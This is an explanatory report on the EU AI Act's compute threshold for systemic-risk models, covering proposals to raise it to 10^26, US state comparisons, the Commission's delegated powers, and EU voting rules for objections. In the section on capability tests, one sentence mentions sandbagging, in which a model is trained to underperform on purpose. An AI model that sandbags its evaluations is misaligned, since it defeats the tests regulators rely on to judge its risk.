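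Developers are also moving compute to activities that the law does not count. Epoch AI thinks that, counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though the final training run was smaller. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. Developers use experiments to learn which training methods work, which makes the final run more productive.

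Counting the compute that the law does include is harder than the simple formula suggests. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer combining ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations. The total could be counted as 10^26, or as 10^25 on the grounds that merging adds little capability. They recommend using the figure for the largest component, but acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. They also report that estimates based on hardware can differ by a factor of two from those based on a model's design. The Commission would find it hard to check from outside whether a provider had kept to the permitted 30% margin.

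### Why regulators still use compute

Despite these weaknesses, Erben and colleagues conclude that compute is the best available measure for a first selection. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check it, at least roughly, without access to the model. A compute threshold also tends to exempt developers with little money. Compute is still related to capability, though less closely than before. Otherwise, Epoch AI could not have estimated compute from test scores.

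The AI researcher Sara Hooker has criticised compute thresholds because small models increasingly outperform larger ones and because neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues largely accept both points. They answer the first by noting that the Commission can designate a dangerous small model individually, so the threshold only has to cover the largest models. That is reasonable as long as the AI Office has the staff to find the dangerous small ones.

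Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on what the upper tier is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If the aim is to watch the newest and strongest models, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model appears, so if the aim is to control capabilities of that kind, the threshold should fall as they take less compute to produce. Erben and colleagues add, however, that a society may learn to defend itself against a dangerous capability, which would then no longer need the same scrutiny.

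### What would happen at 10^26?

Erben and colleagues favour the first aim and recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the upper tier should contain the 10 to 20 most advanced. The JRC published the study, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

The proposal can be tested on real models with Epoch AI's estimates. The last column of the table applies an alternative from the same study, which sets the threshold at one-tenth of the largest known training run. Grok 4 is the largest known, so that threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

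| Model | Estimated training compute | Threshold of 10^26 | Threshold of 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Stays | Stays |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Stays | Stays |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Probably stays | Stays |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Leaves | Stays |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Leaves | Borderline |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Leaves | Borderline |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Leaves | Leaves |
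| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Leaves | Leaves |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Leaves | Leaves |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Leaves | Leaves |

If the threshold were raised to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover 23 of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, including both of Mistral's. It would still cover Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, as well as Grok 4, which came out too late for the list. Dropping many of the 23 would be sensible. GPT-4, for example, was the best model in the world in 2023 but was far behind the best models by 2025.

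The higher threshold would also have missed some of the best models of 2025. The chairs of the code's safety chapter named o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the market. Epoch AI has no training compute figure for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its plausible range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so that model might have fallen below the threshold. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 and would probably have been below it. Grok 4 would have been well above it, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessments did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

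These results depend on uncertain estimates. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too low by the typical factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26 and the model stays above a 10^26 threshold. The test also covers only models from 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs and use more compute for its next flagship than for GPT-4.5. If other leading developers have done the same, a threshold of 10^26 would fit the models of late 2026 much better than those of 2025. The Commission can check this better than outsiders can, because providers have to report to it.

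Erben and colleagues also argue that a higher threshold would help an enforcement body with limited staff. The AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026, whereas the chairs had called for 100. But the Act does not require the Commission to test every model in the upper tier. Providers must evaluate their own models, and the AI Office can decide which ones to examine more closely. A staff shortage is therefore a better reason to set priorities than to release providers from their duties.

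### California and New York

Two American state laws already use a threshold of 10^26 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same figure. Both follow President Biden's 2023 executive order, so their agreement is not independent evidence that 10^26 is the right threshold.

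California combines the threshold with a test of company size. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU has no such condition, so a start-up and Google have the same upper-tier duties if their models are above 10^25 floating-point operations. California also counts integer operations, while the EU's threshold is stated only in floating-point ones. This could matter if developers train more models with integer arithmetic.

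A provider whose model falls between the EU and California thresholds faces the EU's strictest duties for models but is outside California's definition. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would remove most of that difference and let companies use one number when planning a training run. California's number can also become outdated. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

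### Other ways to draw the line

Any fixed number will need changing again. Epoch AI's median forecast is that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 by 2030, so raising the threshold to that level would put off the next change by a few years. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the number twice a year and publishing the range in which it is likely to move, so that developers know what to expect. Each new number would have to allow for training runs doubling in size before the next review.

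A lower threshold would cover efficient models such as Qwen-2.5 72B, but also many others. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025, about ten times as many as above 10^25. Erben and colleagues regard lowering the threshold as a last resort because it would mostly bring in old models. They suggest that exempting models based on their development date could reduce this problem, though it would make the law more complicated.

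A threshold set relative to the largest training run would rise as training runs grow. In Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, 11 notable models a year are within a factor of ten of the largest run, compared with hundreds above any of the fixed thresholds under discussion. The count within a factor of ten ranges from 3 in the conservative scenario to 56 in the aggressive one.

The drawback is that one company's decision would change the duties of all the others. If xAI trained a model ten times as large as Grok 4, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and every other model in the table would leave the tier, though none would be any safer. Developers would find it harder to plan, and a company could announce a huge training run partly to free itself or its partners from regulation. The method also doesn't account for better algorithms, so in the table it treats Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023 the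 same as Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025.

A threshold based on training cost would be easier to understand than one of 10^25 floating-point operations, but cost measures much the same thing as compute and is harder to determine. Regulators would have to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments, and adjust the threshold every year as computing gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues see little benefit in using cost.

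**Capability tests** come closest to the Act's definition, since they measure what a model can do. They would cover a small model that performs like a large one and exempt a large model that performs badly. But a score can change with the wording of a question, most tests cover a narrow field, and a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose (sandbagging). Erben and colleagues think combining a varied set of tests into one score would reduce some of these problems. Timing would remain a problem, because a provider can run the tests only after training the model.

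Measuring **user reach** would draw attention to models that affect many people, whatever their size. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, another JRC study proposes reach as a key indicator of systemic risk and describes how to measure and report it. The objections Google raised in 2023 to counting users also apply to this measure, including that a developer learns the number only after release.

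A threshold based on company size, as in California, protects start-ups from costs they may struggle to bear. Revenue is easy to check but a poor guide to capability, because a start-up can raise enough money for a very large training run before it earns much. Its model would be no less dangerous than the same model from a big company. A revenue test therefore makes more sense for deciding how much paperwork a developer must produce than for deciding whether it must test its model.

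## How can the Commission change the threshold?

The Commission can change the threshold by adopting a delegated act under Article 51(3) of the AI Act. It can raise or lower the number and add capability tests, but it probably cannot abandon compute altogether. A change would take about nine months if everything went smoothly and up to 18 months if not.

### Is the Commission obliged to act?

Under Article 51(3) in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in the article's first two paragraphs and to supplement benchmarks and indicators. It must do this "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art".

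Under the Act, the Commission "shall adopt" updates to the threshold, and in EU legislation "shall" creates a duty. In the neighbouring articles, the Commission "is empowered" to update the criteria for designating models, so it may choose not to. The difference looks deliberate, because the negotiators changed the threshold wording from an option to "shall adopt" only in the last days of the 2023 talks.

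Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission judges in the first instance whether an amendment is necessary, so it keeps much of the discretion that "shall" would otherwise remove. The article contains no deadline or review date, and no trigger such as a maximum number of models in the upper tier.

Parliament and Council have imposed stricter duties on the Commission in other areas. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The same law added Article 2(13) to the AI Act, on overlaps with product legislation, with a deadline of 2 August 2027 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also amended the article on delegated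 powers but set no date for the compute threshold.

The Commission has to act once the threshold plainly no longer reflects the state of the art. Until then it has wide latitude, and a court would probably step in only if the Commission's judgement were clearly wrong. The Commission tends to understate this duty by describing the update as a choice. Its question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, states that it "may update" the threshold, and the law firm Freshfields understates the duty in the same way by using "may".

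The Act does not define "state of the art". The best guide is its definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. The Commission reads the term the same way on its question-and-answer page, where it describes the purpose of an update as continuing to single out the most advanced models. By that standard, the case for an update is strong, because the presumption still covers GPT-4, a model from early 2023.

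### Can the number go down as well as up?

"Amend" can mean raising or lowering the threshold. *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, also leaves the direction open, calling 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should be "adjusted over time". Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

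Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, while increased hardware efficiency is mainly a reason to raise it.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons, a law firm that publishes legal news, that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute. He did not say whether the threshold should rise or fall.

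### Can the Commission use a different measure?

Article 51(3) allows the Commission to "amend" the thresholds and "supplement" benchmarks and indicators, so it can add a new benchmark. The recital also calls for measures of capability alongside compute, which it describes as only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability. Any measure should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and may take account of how many users the model could affect.

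The plural "thresholds" is puzzling because the second paragraph of Article 51 contains only one number, 10^25, and the first contains none. The word may be left over from the November 2023 draft, which had a second automatic trigger based on business users. The Commission interprets the word broadly and believes it could change the existing value, add new thresholds, or do both.

The Commission has commissioned some of the preparatory research. In October 2025 its Joint Research Centre (2025) released six studies by outside experts it had organised between September 2024 and June 2025. They include studies of compute thresholds and user reach, a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities, and a review of safety benchmarks.

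The effect of a new test depends as much on how it is combined with the compute threshold as on the test itself. Suppose the Commission chose a benchmark score of 80. If the presumption covered models that reached either 10^25 training operations or a score of 80, the tier would grow to include efficient small models. If models had to reach both, the tier would shrink because large models with poor scores would drop out. The either-or version fits the word "supplement" better because it would leave the compute presumption intact.

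Setting the threshold by a formula, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run, would be riskier. The threshold would then move whenever a developer completed a larger run, and Parliament and Council would have no chance to object. Article 51(3) gives them that chance each time the Commission amends the threshold, so a self-adjusting number would arguably bypass a safeguard they wrote into the law.

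### The limits in the EU Treaty

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union governs all delegated acts. Under its terms, as reproduced by the think tank cep, a law may let the Commission supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of that law, but must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Only Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements of an area. Delegated acts must also apply generally, so the Commission cannot use one to put a single named model into the upper tier and must designate that model individually instead.

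The treaty does not define "essential". The leading ruling on its meaning is *Case C-355/10* (2012). The Schengen Borders Code, the law on the EU's external borders, allowed additional measures on surveillance. In 2010 the Council used this power to adopt rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU border agency. The rules allowed border guards to stop and search ships and take the people aboard them to a country outside the EU. The Court of Justice annulled the rules at Parliament's request.

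The court reasoned that the rules involved political choices between conflicting interests and interfered with people's fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to decide. It also held that the boundary between essential and non-essential elements depends on objective factors that judges can review. Two years earlier, a Parliament resolution summarised by Parltrack, a site that tracks EU legislation, had described delegation as covering whatever the legislature does not consider essential. The ruling rejected that approach. Parliament and Council therefore did not settle whether the threshold is essential merely by writing Article 51(3).

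The power at issue in the 2012 case predated Article 290, but Chamon (2013), a legal scholar, considered the case vitally important for delegated acts because the article draws the same line between essential and non-essential elements. Within three weeks of the ruling, the Council's lawyers sent the member states' ambassadors a note on the distinction, *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (Council of the EU, 2012).

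A later case, C-286/14 (2016), bears more closely on the threshold. The Commission had the power to add detail to the funding priorities in a law on transport, energy and telecoms networks, and it did so by rewriting an annex of the law. The court annulled the measure because a power to supplement a law allows the Commission to fill in details but not to change the legislature's text, which requires a power to amend.

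The second case concerned the Commission's delegated act on energy labels for vacuum cleaners, under which laboratories tested the machines with an empty dust container. Dyson, whose bagless cleaners competed with models that can lose suction as the bag fills, argued that the results did not show energy consumption during use, which the underlying law required. The Court of Justice agreed in 2017 that this requirement was an essential element, and the EU's General Court annulled the act in 2018. So a technical choice about measurement can also break the rule if it defeats the purpose of the law.

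### Three changes put to the test

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 should be within the Commission's power. The Act's essential choices are to have an upper tier, to put models with high-impact capabilities in it, and to give their providers certain duties. The number only helps to identify those models, and Article 51(3) expressly allows the Commission to amend it. The three models that Epoch AI estimates to be above 10^26 would still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

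An opponent could object that a threshold of 10^26 would miss some of the most advanced models, as it would probably have missed GPT-5 in 2025. The Commission could answer that it can designate such models individually. That answer would be weaker at 10^27, because the presumption would cover no model for which Epoch AI has published an estimate, and the Commission would have to rely entirely on designation. A court might well find that the Commission had then removed part of the system while claiming to update a number.

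Lowering the threshold to 10^24 has the same legal form but a weaker justification. Supporters could argue that algorithms have improved. At the rates of improvement that Epoch AI cites, a capability that took 10^25 operations would take between 6.7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 three years later. 10^24 lies inside that range, so it is a reasonable estimate of the compute now needed to match the best models of late 2023.

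The best models of late 2023 are no longer the state of the art, so a threshold of 10^24 would bring in many models far behind the current leaders. It would also impose testing and security duties on companies that the legislature may not have meant to cover, which makes the change look more like a political choice. The Commission would need evidence that models just above 10^24 match the leaders. A smaller reduction, aimed at efficient recent models, would be easier to defend.

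Replacing compute with a capability test is the hardest case. The argument for it is that compute is only a stand-in for capability, so a good test would serve the essential purpose better than an operation count. Article 51 already provides for evaluating models with "indicators and benchmarks".

However, the Commission may amend the compute threshold but may only supplement the benchmarks. Article 51(3) does not clearly allow it to delete the presumption in the second paragraph, and the 2016 ruling suggests that judges take the difference between "amend" and "supplement" seriously. A benchmark score would also come too late for the notification system, because *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, ties notification to the planning of compute before training. Keeping the compute threshold and adding a capability test would achieve most of the same result with far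 less legal risk.

### From first draft to entry into force

Article 97 sets out the procedure, and the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI* contains the amended text. The AI Office would probably prepare the draft. Under Recital 111, the office should consult scientists, industry and civil society on the threshold, and it can also use the Joint Research Centre's studies.

Before adopting the act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state, but it does not need their approval. Parliament and the Council receive all documents at the same time as these experts and can send their own experts to the meetings, according to a recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy.

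The AI Board also discusses draft delegated acts. The European Commission has published dates for ten meetings between September 2024 and November 2026, spaced six weeks to almost four months apart. A draft that just misses a meeting could therefore wait for months, unless the members discuss it in writing or in a subgroup.

The Commission then normally publishes the draft online for four weeks so that anyone can comment. After the Commission revises the draft, its departments have to agree on the text, translators prepare the language versions, and the Commission formally adopts it. It must then notify Parliament and the Council immediately. This step is quick. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) on reporting cyber incidents in finance is dated 23 October 2024, and the cover note to the Council is dated the next day.

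Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, compared with two under many EU laws, including the machinery rules as amended in 2026. Either institution can extend the period by another three months, and the Commission cannot refuse. If both announce early that they will not object, the delegated act can proceed immediately.

If neither the Parliament nor the Council objects, the Commission publishes the act in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. It enters into force on the date it specifies, or 20 days after publication if it specifies none. The act on cyber incidents, which had the same three-month objection period, appeared in the Official Journal on 20 February 2025, about four months after adoption.

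The table shows two ways a change to the threshold could plausibly proceed. The AI Act sets only the length of the objection period. The other figures are estimates based on the steps above.

| Stage | Smooth course | Slow course |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and gathering evidence | 2 months | 4 months |
| National experts and AI Board | 1 month | 3 months |
| Public feedback | 1 month | 1 month |
| Revision, internal approval and translation | 1 month | 3 months |
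| Objection period | 3 months | 6 months |
| Publication and entry into force | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 9 months | 18 months |

A draft begun in January 2027 would thus produce a new threshold between October 2027 and July 2028. Political disagreement inside the Commission could delay it, since no deadline applies before adoption. Article 97 lacks the urgency procedure that some other EU laws contain, which lets a delegated act take effect immediately.

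The delay affects which number the Commission should choose. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI's long-term trend suggests, it would more than triple in nine months and grow about elevenfold in eighteen. The largest runs seem to have grown more slowly recently, but a threshold that fits the models known at the time of drafting could still be out of date when it took effect, so the Commission would have to base the number on a forecast.

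The timetable also makes very frequent updates impractical. The Commission could review the threshold twice a year, as Erben and colleagues suggested, but the objection period alone would take up half of each six-month cycle, or all of it if Parliament or the Council asked for an extension. Updating the threshold every one to two years is more realistic.

### Powers over the criteria and the counting method

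Two other delegated powers affect which models belong in the upper tier. The first concerns Annex XIII, which lists the criteria the Commission weighs when it designates a model individually. Article 52(4) lets the Commission amend the annex by "specifying and updating the criteria".

Some of the criteria are already broad. According to Springlex's *Annex XIII*, the Commission can judge training compute by a model's estimated cost, training time or energy use, which helps when a developer has not disclosed the number of operations. It can also consider special kinds of input and output, such as biological sequences. An update could, for example, add a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or define autonomy more precisely. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it, and the Commission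 could change that figure too.

The phrase "specifying and updating" suggests that the Commission would be working from the existing list in Annex XIII, so removing most of the list would be hard to justify. Changing the annex does not by itself move any model into or out of the tier, because the Commission still has to decide on each one, but it can make future designations easier or harder to defend in court.

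Article 53(5) gives the Commission a second power, which is to set measurement and calculation methods so that providers' documentation is comparable and verifiable (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up version of the Act). This documentation is the technical file described in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, and the article refers in particular to the entries on computing resources and energy consumption.

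The method for counting compute currently comes from an annex to the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), which do not bind companies. A delegated act would be binding, and it could require a smaller margin of error than the 30% the guidelines accept or settle how to count compute for a model assembled from several others. When a developer merges ten equal models, the counting rule can change the total tenfold, which is as large as the proposed change to the threshold.

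Article 53(5) covers documentation, while Article 51 determines who is in the upper tier, so a provider could argue that a counting method adopted for one purpose does not bind it for the other. But the provider would be in an awkward position if it reported 1.1 × 10^25 operations in the technical file and then told the Commission that the model was below the threshold. Under the reasoning in the vacuum cleaner case, a counting rule could also conflict with the purpose of the Act if it ignored a large part of the computing behind a model's capabilities.

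Article 53(6) also lets the Commission amend the documentation lists in Annexes XI and XII. The Commission could use this power to ask for more detail about compute, which would give it better evidence for the next change to the threshold. All of these delegated acts follow the procedure in Article 97 and have the same objection period.

### How long the power lasts

The Commission's power to change the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of this power at least nine months before the period ends, by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end, by about the start of May 2029.

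The 2026 amendment rewrote these paragraphs but kept the terms for Article 51(3). It added two powers, including one over overlaps with product legislation, and gave them their own five-year period from 27 July 2026. The powers over Annex XIII and measurement methods have the same dates as the power over the threshold.

Parliament or Council can also revoke a delegation at any time. The decision takes effect the day after publication or on a later date it specifies. It can revoke only the power to change the threshold. Delegated acts already in force remain valid.

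Revocation would therefore freeze the threshold at 10^25, unless the Commission had already changed it, for example to 10^26. Any later change would take a new law. A government that feared a lower threshold might find revocation useful, but one that wanted a higher threshold would lose the easiest way to get it.

### What if the Commission never acts?

Article 265 of the same treaty allows a lawsuit against an EU institution that fails to do what the law requires. A member state, Parliament or the Council would first have to call on the Commission to act. If the Commission did not define its position within two months, whichever of them had made the request would have two more months to go to court.

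Sweden won such a case against the Commission in 2015. An EU law on biocides, products such as disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 with scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline because it wanted to study the economic impact first. The General Court ruled that the duty was clear and that nothing in the law allowed the Commission to wait for such a study. France was among the governments that supported Sweden.

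The same action over the compute threshold would be harder to win. The biocides law set a deadline, whereas Article 51(3) requires an update only "when necessary". A government would have to prove that an update had become so clearly necessary that the Commission had no reasonable choice but to make it. It could cite the Commission spokesperson's statement on the number of models above the threshold, and Bertuzzi's April 2026 report that experts and governments had urged an update. The Commission could reply that the evidence is mixed and that it is still monitoring the market.

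Companies would have an even harder time forcing a change in court. A provider that wants a higher threshold would be asking for a general rule, and private parties can rarely sue an institution for failing to adopt one. They have a better chance of challenging a delegated act once it exists, as Dyson did.

Even a successful lawsuit would not determine the direction of the change. The court could declare that the Commission had broken the law by failing to act, and the Commission would then have to adopt a delegated act, but it would still choose the number. A government that sued hoping for a threshold of 10^26 might get 2 × 10^25, or 10^25 with a capability test added.

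## Can France or other governments block a change?

France alone cannot block a change to the compute threshold. If the Commission changes it by delegated act, France can stop the change only with the support of at least 19 other governments or a majority of the European Parliament. A new law is easier to block, because four governments are enough if their countries have more than 35% of the EU's population. Governments can also press the Commission before it adopts a delegated act, as France has done successfully in energy policy.

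### The majority needed to object

Either Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act by objecting to it in time. Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) requires a majority of Parliament's component members or a qualified majority in the Council. Parliament has 720 members, so its objection needs 361 votes, and abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against it.

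The EU has two kinds of qualified majority, and the Council needs the higher one, the reinforced qualified majority, to object. Article 16(4) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) sets the usual majority at 55% of the Council's members, at least 15 of them, representing 65% of the population. Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, also in the EUR-Lex edition, raises the 55% to 72% when the Council is not voting on a proposal from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. The higher threshold applies to an objection because the Commission does not propose that the Council reject the Commission's own act. Seventy-two percent of 27 is 19.44, so the objectors need 20 states.

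Blocking one EU act in 2022 required 20 of the 27 member states, according to DW's *European Parliament backs 'green' gas and nuclear energy* (2022). In 2019, when the United Kingdom was still a member, the requirement was 21 of 28, according to Agence Europe's *Member States will officially reject list of non-EU countries*.

Germany has 18.47% of the EU's 452 million people, France 15.18%, Italy 13.19%, Spain 10.86% and Poland 8.29%, according to the 2026 figures in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025). Romania comes next with 4.21%. The Council updates the figures every January, so a vote in 2027 would use slightly different ones.

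France, Germany and Italy together have 46.84% of the EU's population, but an objection needs 20 states, so they would have to win over 17 others. Any 17 would be enough, since even the 17 smallest would bring the total to 65.2% of the population.

A government that supports the Commission's act has a much easier task. It needs only eight states, including itself, to stay out of the objection, or a smaller group with more than 35% of the EU's population. These states can abstain, because an abstention counts as a vote against the objection, according to *Qualified majority*, the Council of the EU's guide to its voting rules.

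France and Germany, which reportedly sought a higher threshold in 2025, together have 33.65% of the EU's population. If the other 25 governments all objected to an increase, their objection would pass with 66.35%. France and Germany could prevent that if Bulgaria, with 1.42%, joined them, but Denmark, with 1.32%, would be slightly too small.

### The majority needed for a new law

For a new law, supporters must assemble a Council majority of at least 15 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Parliament must also agree, normally by a simple majority of the votes cast at first reading. Opponents can block the law in the Council with 13 states of any size, or with at least four states that together have more than 35% of the population. Three states can't block it on their own, even if they have more than 35% of the population.

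That rule prevents the three largest states from blocking a law by themselves. According to Table.Media, the opposition of France, Germany and Italy in November 2023 left no qualified majority for binding model rules. The three had enough population to block, but they also needed at least one more government to vote against the rules or abstain. They would probably have found one, since other governments had also spoken against the rules earlier that month.

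France has several ways to form a blocking minority. If Germany joins it, they need two more states with over 1.35% of the EU's population between them, such as Austria and Malta. France, Italy and Poland together have 36.66% of the population, so they would need only one more state, of any size.

### Three possible disputes

The table shows how these rules apply to three disputes, using the 2026 population figures. In the second and third, all 24 other governments vote against France, Germany and Italy.

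| Dispute | Majority needed | Votes for that majority | Result in the Council | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission lowers the threshold and France objects | 20 states and 65% to object | 1 state, 15.18% | The lower threshold stands | France is 19 states and 49.82 percentage points short |
| The Commission raises the threshold and 24 states object | 20 states and 65% to object | 24 states, 53.16% | The higher threshold stands | The objectors have 4 states to spare but are 11.84 points short |
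| A new law adds a lower tier and 24 states support it | 15 states and 65%, or fewer than 4 opponents | 24 states, 53.16% | The law passes | France, Germany and Italy are 1 state short of blocking it |

If Germany and Italy joined France in objecting to a lower threshold, they would still be 17 states and 18.16 percentage points of the EU's population short of the majority needed to block it. The same three countries can stop the rest of the Council from blocking an increase. France therefore has far more formal power to protect a change it supports than to block one it opposes.

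The three countries win the vote on the higher threshold but lose the one on the new law because the four-state minimum applies only to the ordinary majority. Article 238(2) defines the reinforced majority as 72% of the states and 65% of the population, and does not mention a minimum number of opponents. The next paragraph, which covers votes in which only some states take part, supports this reading because it includes a minimum for the ordinary majority but not for the reinforced one. Someone could still argue that the minimum in Article 16(4) applies to both, so the three would be safer if a fourth government abstained.

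France, Germany and Italy would need that fourth government to block the new law anyway. Even Malta, with 0.13% of the EU's population, would be enough to give them a blocking minority. A law that all three strongly oppose is therefore unlikely to pass.

Parliament can object to either delegated act without the Council, so 361 MEPs could stop an increase that the three governments had protected in the Council. They could also block a lower threshold that France had no hope of defeating there. France elects 81 MEPs, who belong to rival political groups and often vote against their government, so the French government would need support from parties in many countries.

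Neither institution can change the Commission's number, so each must also either accept it or object to it as a whole. Suppose a government wanted a threshold of 10^26 and the Commission chose 3 × 10^25. A successful objection would keep the threshold at 10^25, which the government liked even less. Objecting helps only those who prefer the existing threshold to the new one, so the Commission can often avoid an objection by making a smaller change.

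### How often objections succeed

Parliament and the Council rarely veto delegated acts. *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking* (Kaeding, 2017) counted 545 delegated acts submitted between December 2009 and April 2017. Parliament vetoed six and the Council two. Another 27 objections failed in Parliament, 16 in committee and 11 in the full chamber.

According to its report on the 2019–2024 term, the European Parliament had received 1,713 delegated acts since the procedure began and had objected to 16, just under 1%. Members voted down another 15 proposed objections in that term alone.

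The sixteen vetoes show that the power is real, and one of them concerned a numerical threshold. In April 2024 Parliament rejected the Commission's definition of engineered nanomaterials in food by 388 votes to 188, with 47 abstentions. The definition would have applied to a substance only if at least 50% of its particles were small enough. According to Parltrack's summary of the resolution, Parliament argued that the 50% figure lacked a sound scientific basis and noted that the EU's food safety authority had suggested a lower one, such as 10%. Parliament had already vetoed an earlier definition of these materials. A new compute threshold could be challenged on similar grounds, especially as nobody has identified a point at which models become dangerous.

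The Council's two early vetoes concerned access to a secure service of the Galileo satellite system and the format of research spending data. It used its veto at least twice more in 2019. In one case, 27 of the 28 governments opposed a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. France was among the first to object, according to Agence Europe's *Several objections to Council's list of high-risk third countries regarding money laundering*.

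The other veto in 2019 is a better guide to a dispute over AI, because it concerned industrial policy. The Commission had proposed a Wi-Fi-based standard for communication between cars, but many governments preferred 5G. Autovista24's *European nations oust WiFi connected car plans in favour of 5G* (2019) reported that 21 states, including Germany, France and Italy, opposed the act and seven supported it. Blocking it required 21 states, so the act would have survived if one opponent had switched sides. Agence Europe's *EU Council confirms objection to delegated act* (2019) noted that Parliament had already cleared the act, so the Council can stop an act on its own.

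France would find it harder to build that alliance against a lower compute threshold. A standard for connected cars affects roads and telecoms companies in most EU countries, but few countries have a developer that trains models with anywhere near 10^25 operations. Kaeding argues that governments mainly consider how an act affects their own country and seldom work to stop one that affects it little.

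Vetoes are rare partly because most delegated acts are routine, but disputed acts also tend to survive. In October 2025, for example, ministers accepted a recommendation not to reject the Commission's definition of low-carbon hydrogen, and Parliament did not object, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council does not oppose delegated act on 'low-carbon' hydrogen* (2025).

### The dispute over gas and nuclear energy

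France's vote carries little weight, but France can achieve much by other means, as its experience with the EU taxonomy shows. The taxonomy is a list of economic activities that investors may market as green. When the Commission presented the first delegated act on climate in April 2021, it left out gas and nuclear energy and promised to deal with them in a supplementary act.

Sustainable Investor's *Gas and nuclear holding taxonomy hostage* reported that several governments did not want to approve the first act until they had seen the proposal for the other one. The Council asked for two more months to examine the first act. About a dozen states, including France, Finland and Sweden, still opposed it when that period ended in December, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission welcomes adoption of first delegated act on EU taxonomy*. They were roughly eight states short of blocking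 it, and the act applied from 1 January 2022.

France lost that contest but got what it wanted on nuclear energy. The Commission's supplementary act classified certain gas and nuclear projects as green, for a limited time and under conditions. Enerdata's *EU court upholds nuclear and gas green label, rejects Austria's challenge* attributes the decision to pressure from countries including France, Poland and Romania. This time, the act's opponents needed 20 governments to block it.

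The opponents failed in both institutions. On 6 July 2022, 278 MEPs voted to object, 328 voted against and 33 abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Taxonomy*. An objection needed 353 votes at the time, so they were 75 short. The Council used a silence procedure, in which a text goes through unless governments object before a deadline. Agence Europe (2022) reported that the deadline passed five days after the Parliament's vote without enough states in opposition.

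Austria sued the Commission later that year. Some lawyers thought the case against the act was strong. According to a commentary in EU Law Live, calling nuclear power sustainable was a political choice, which the treaty reserves for the legislature. Member states' positions on nuclear power ranged from Germany's complete exit to plans for new reactors elsewhere.

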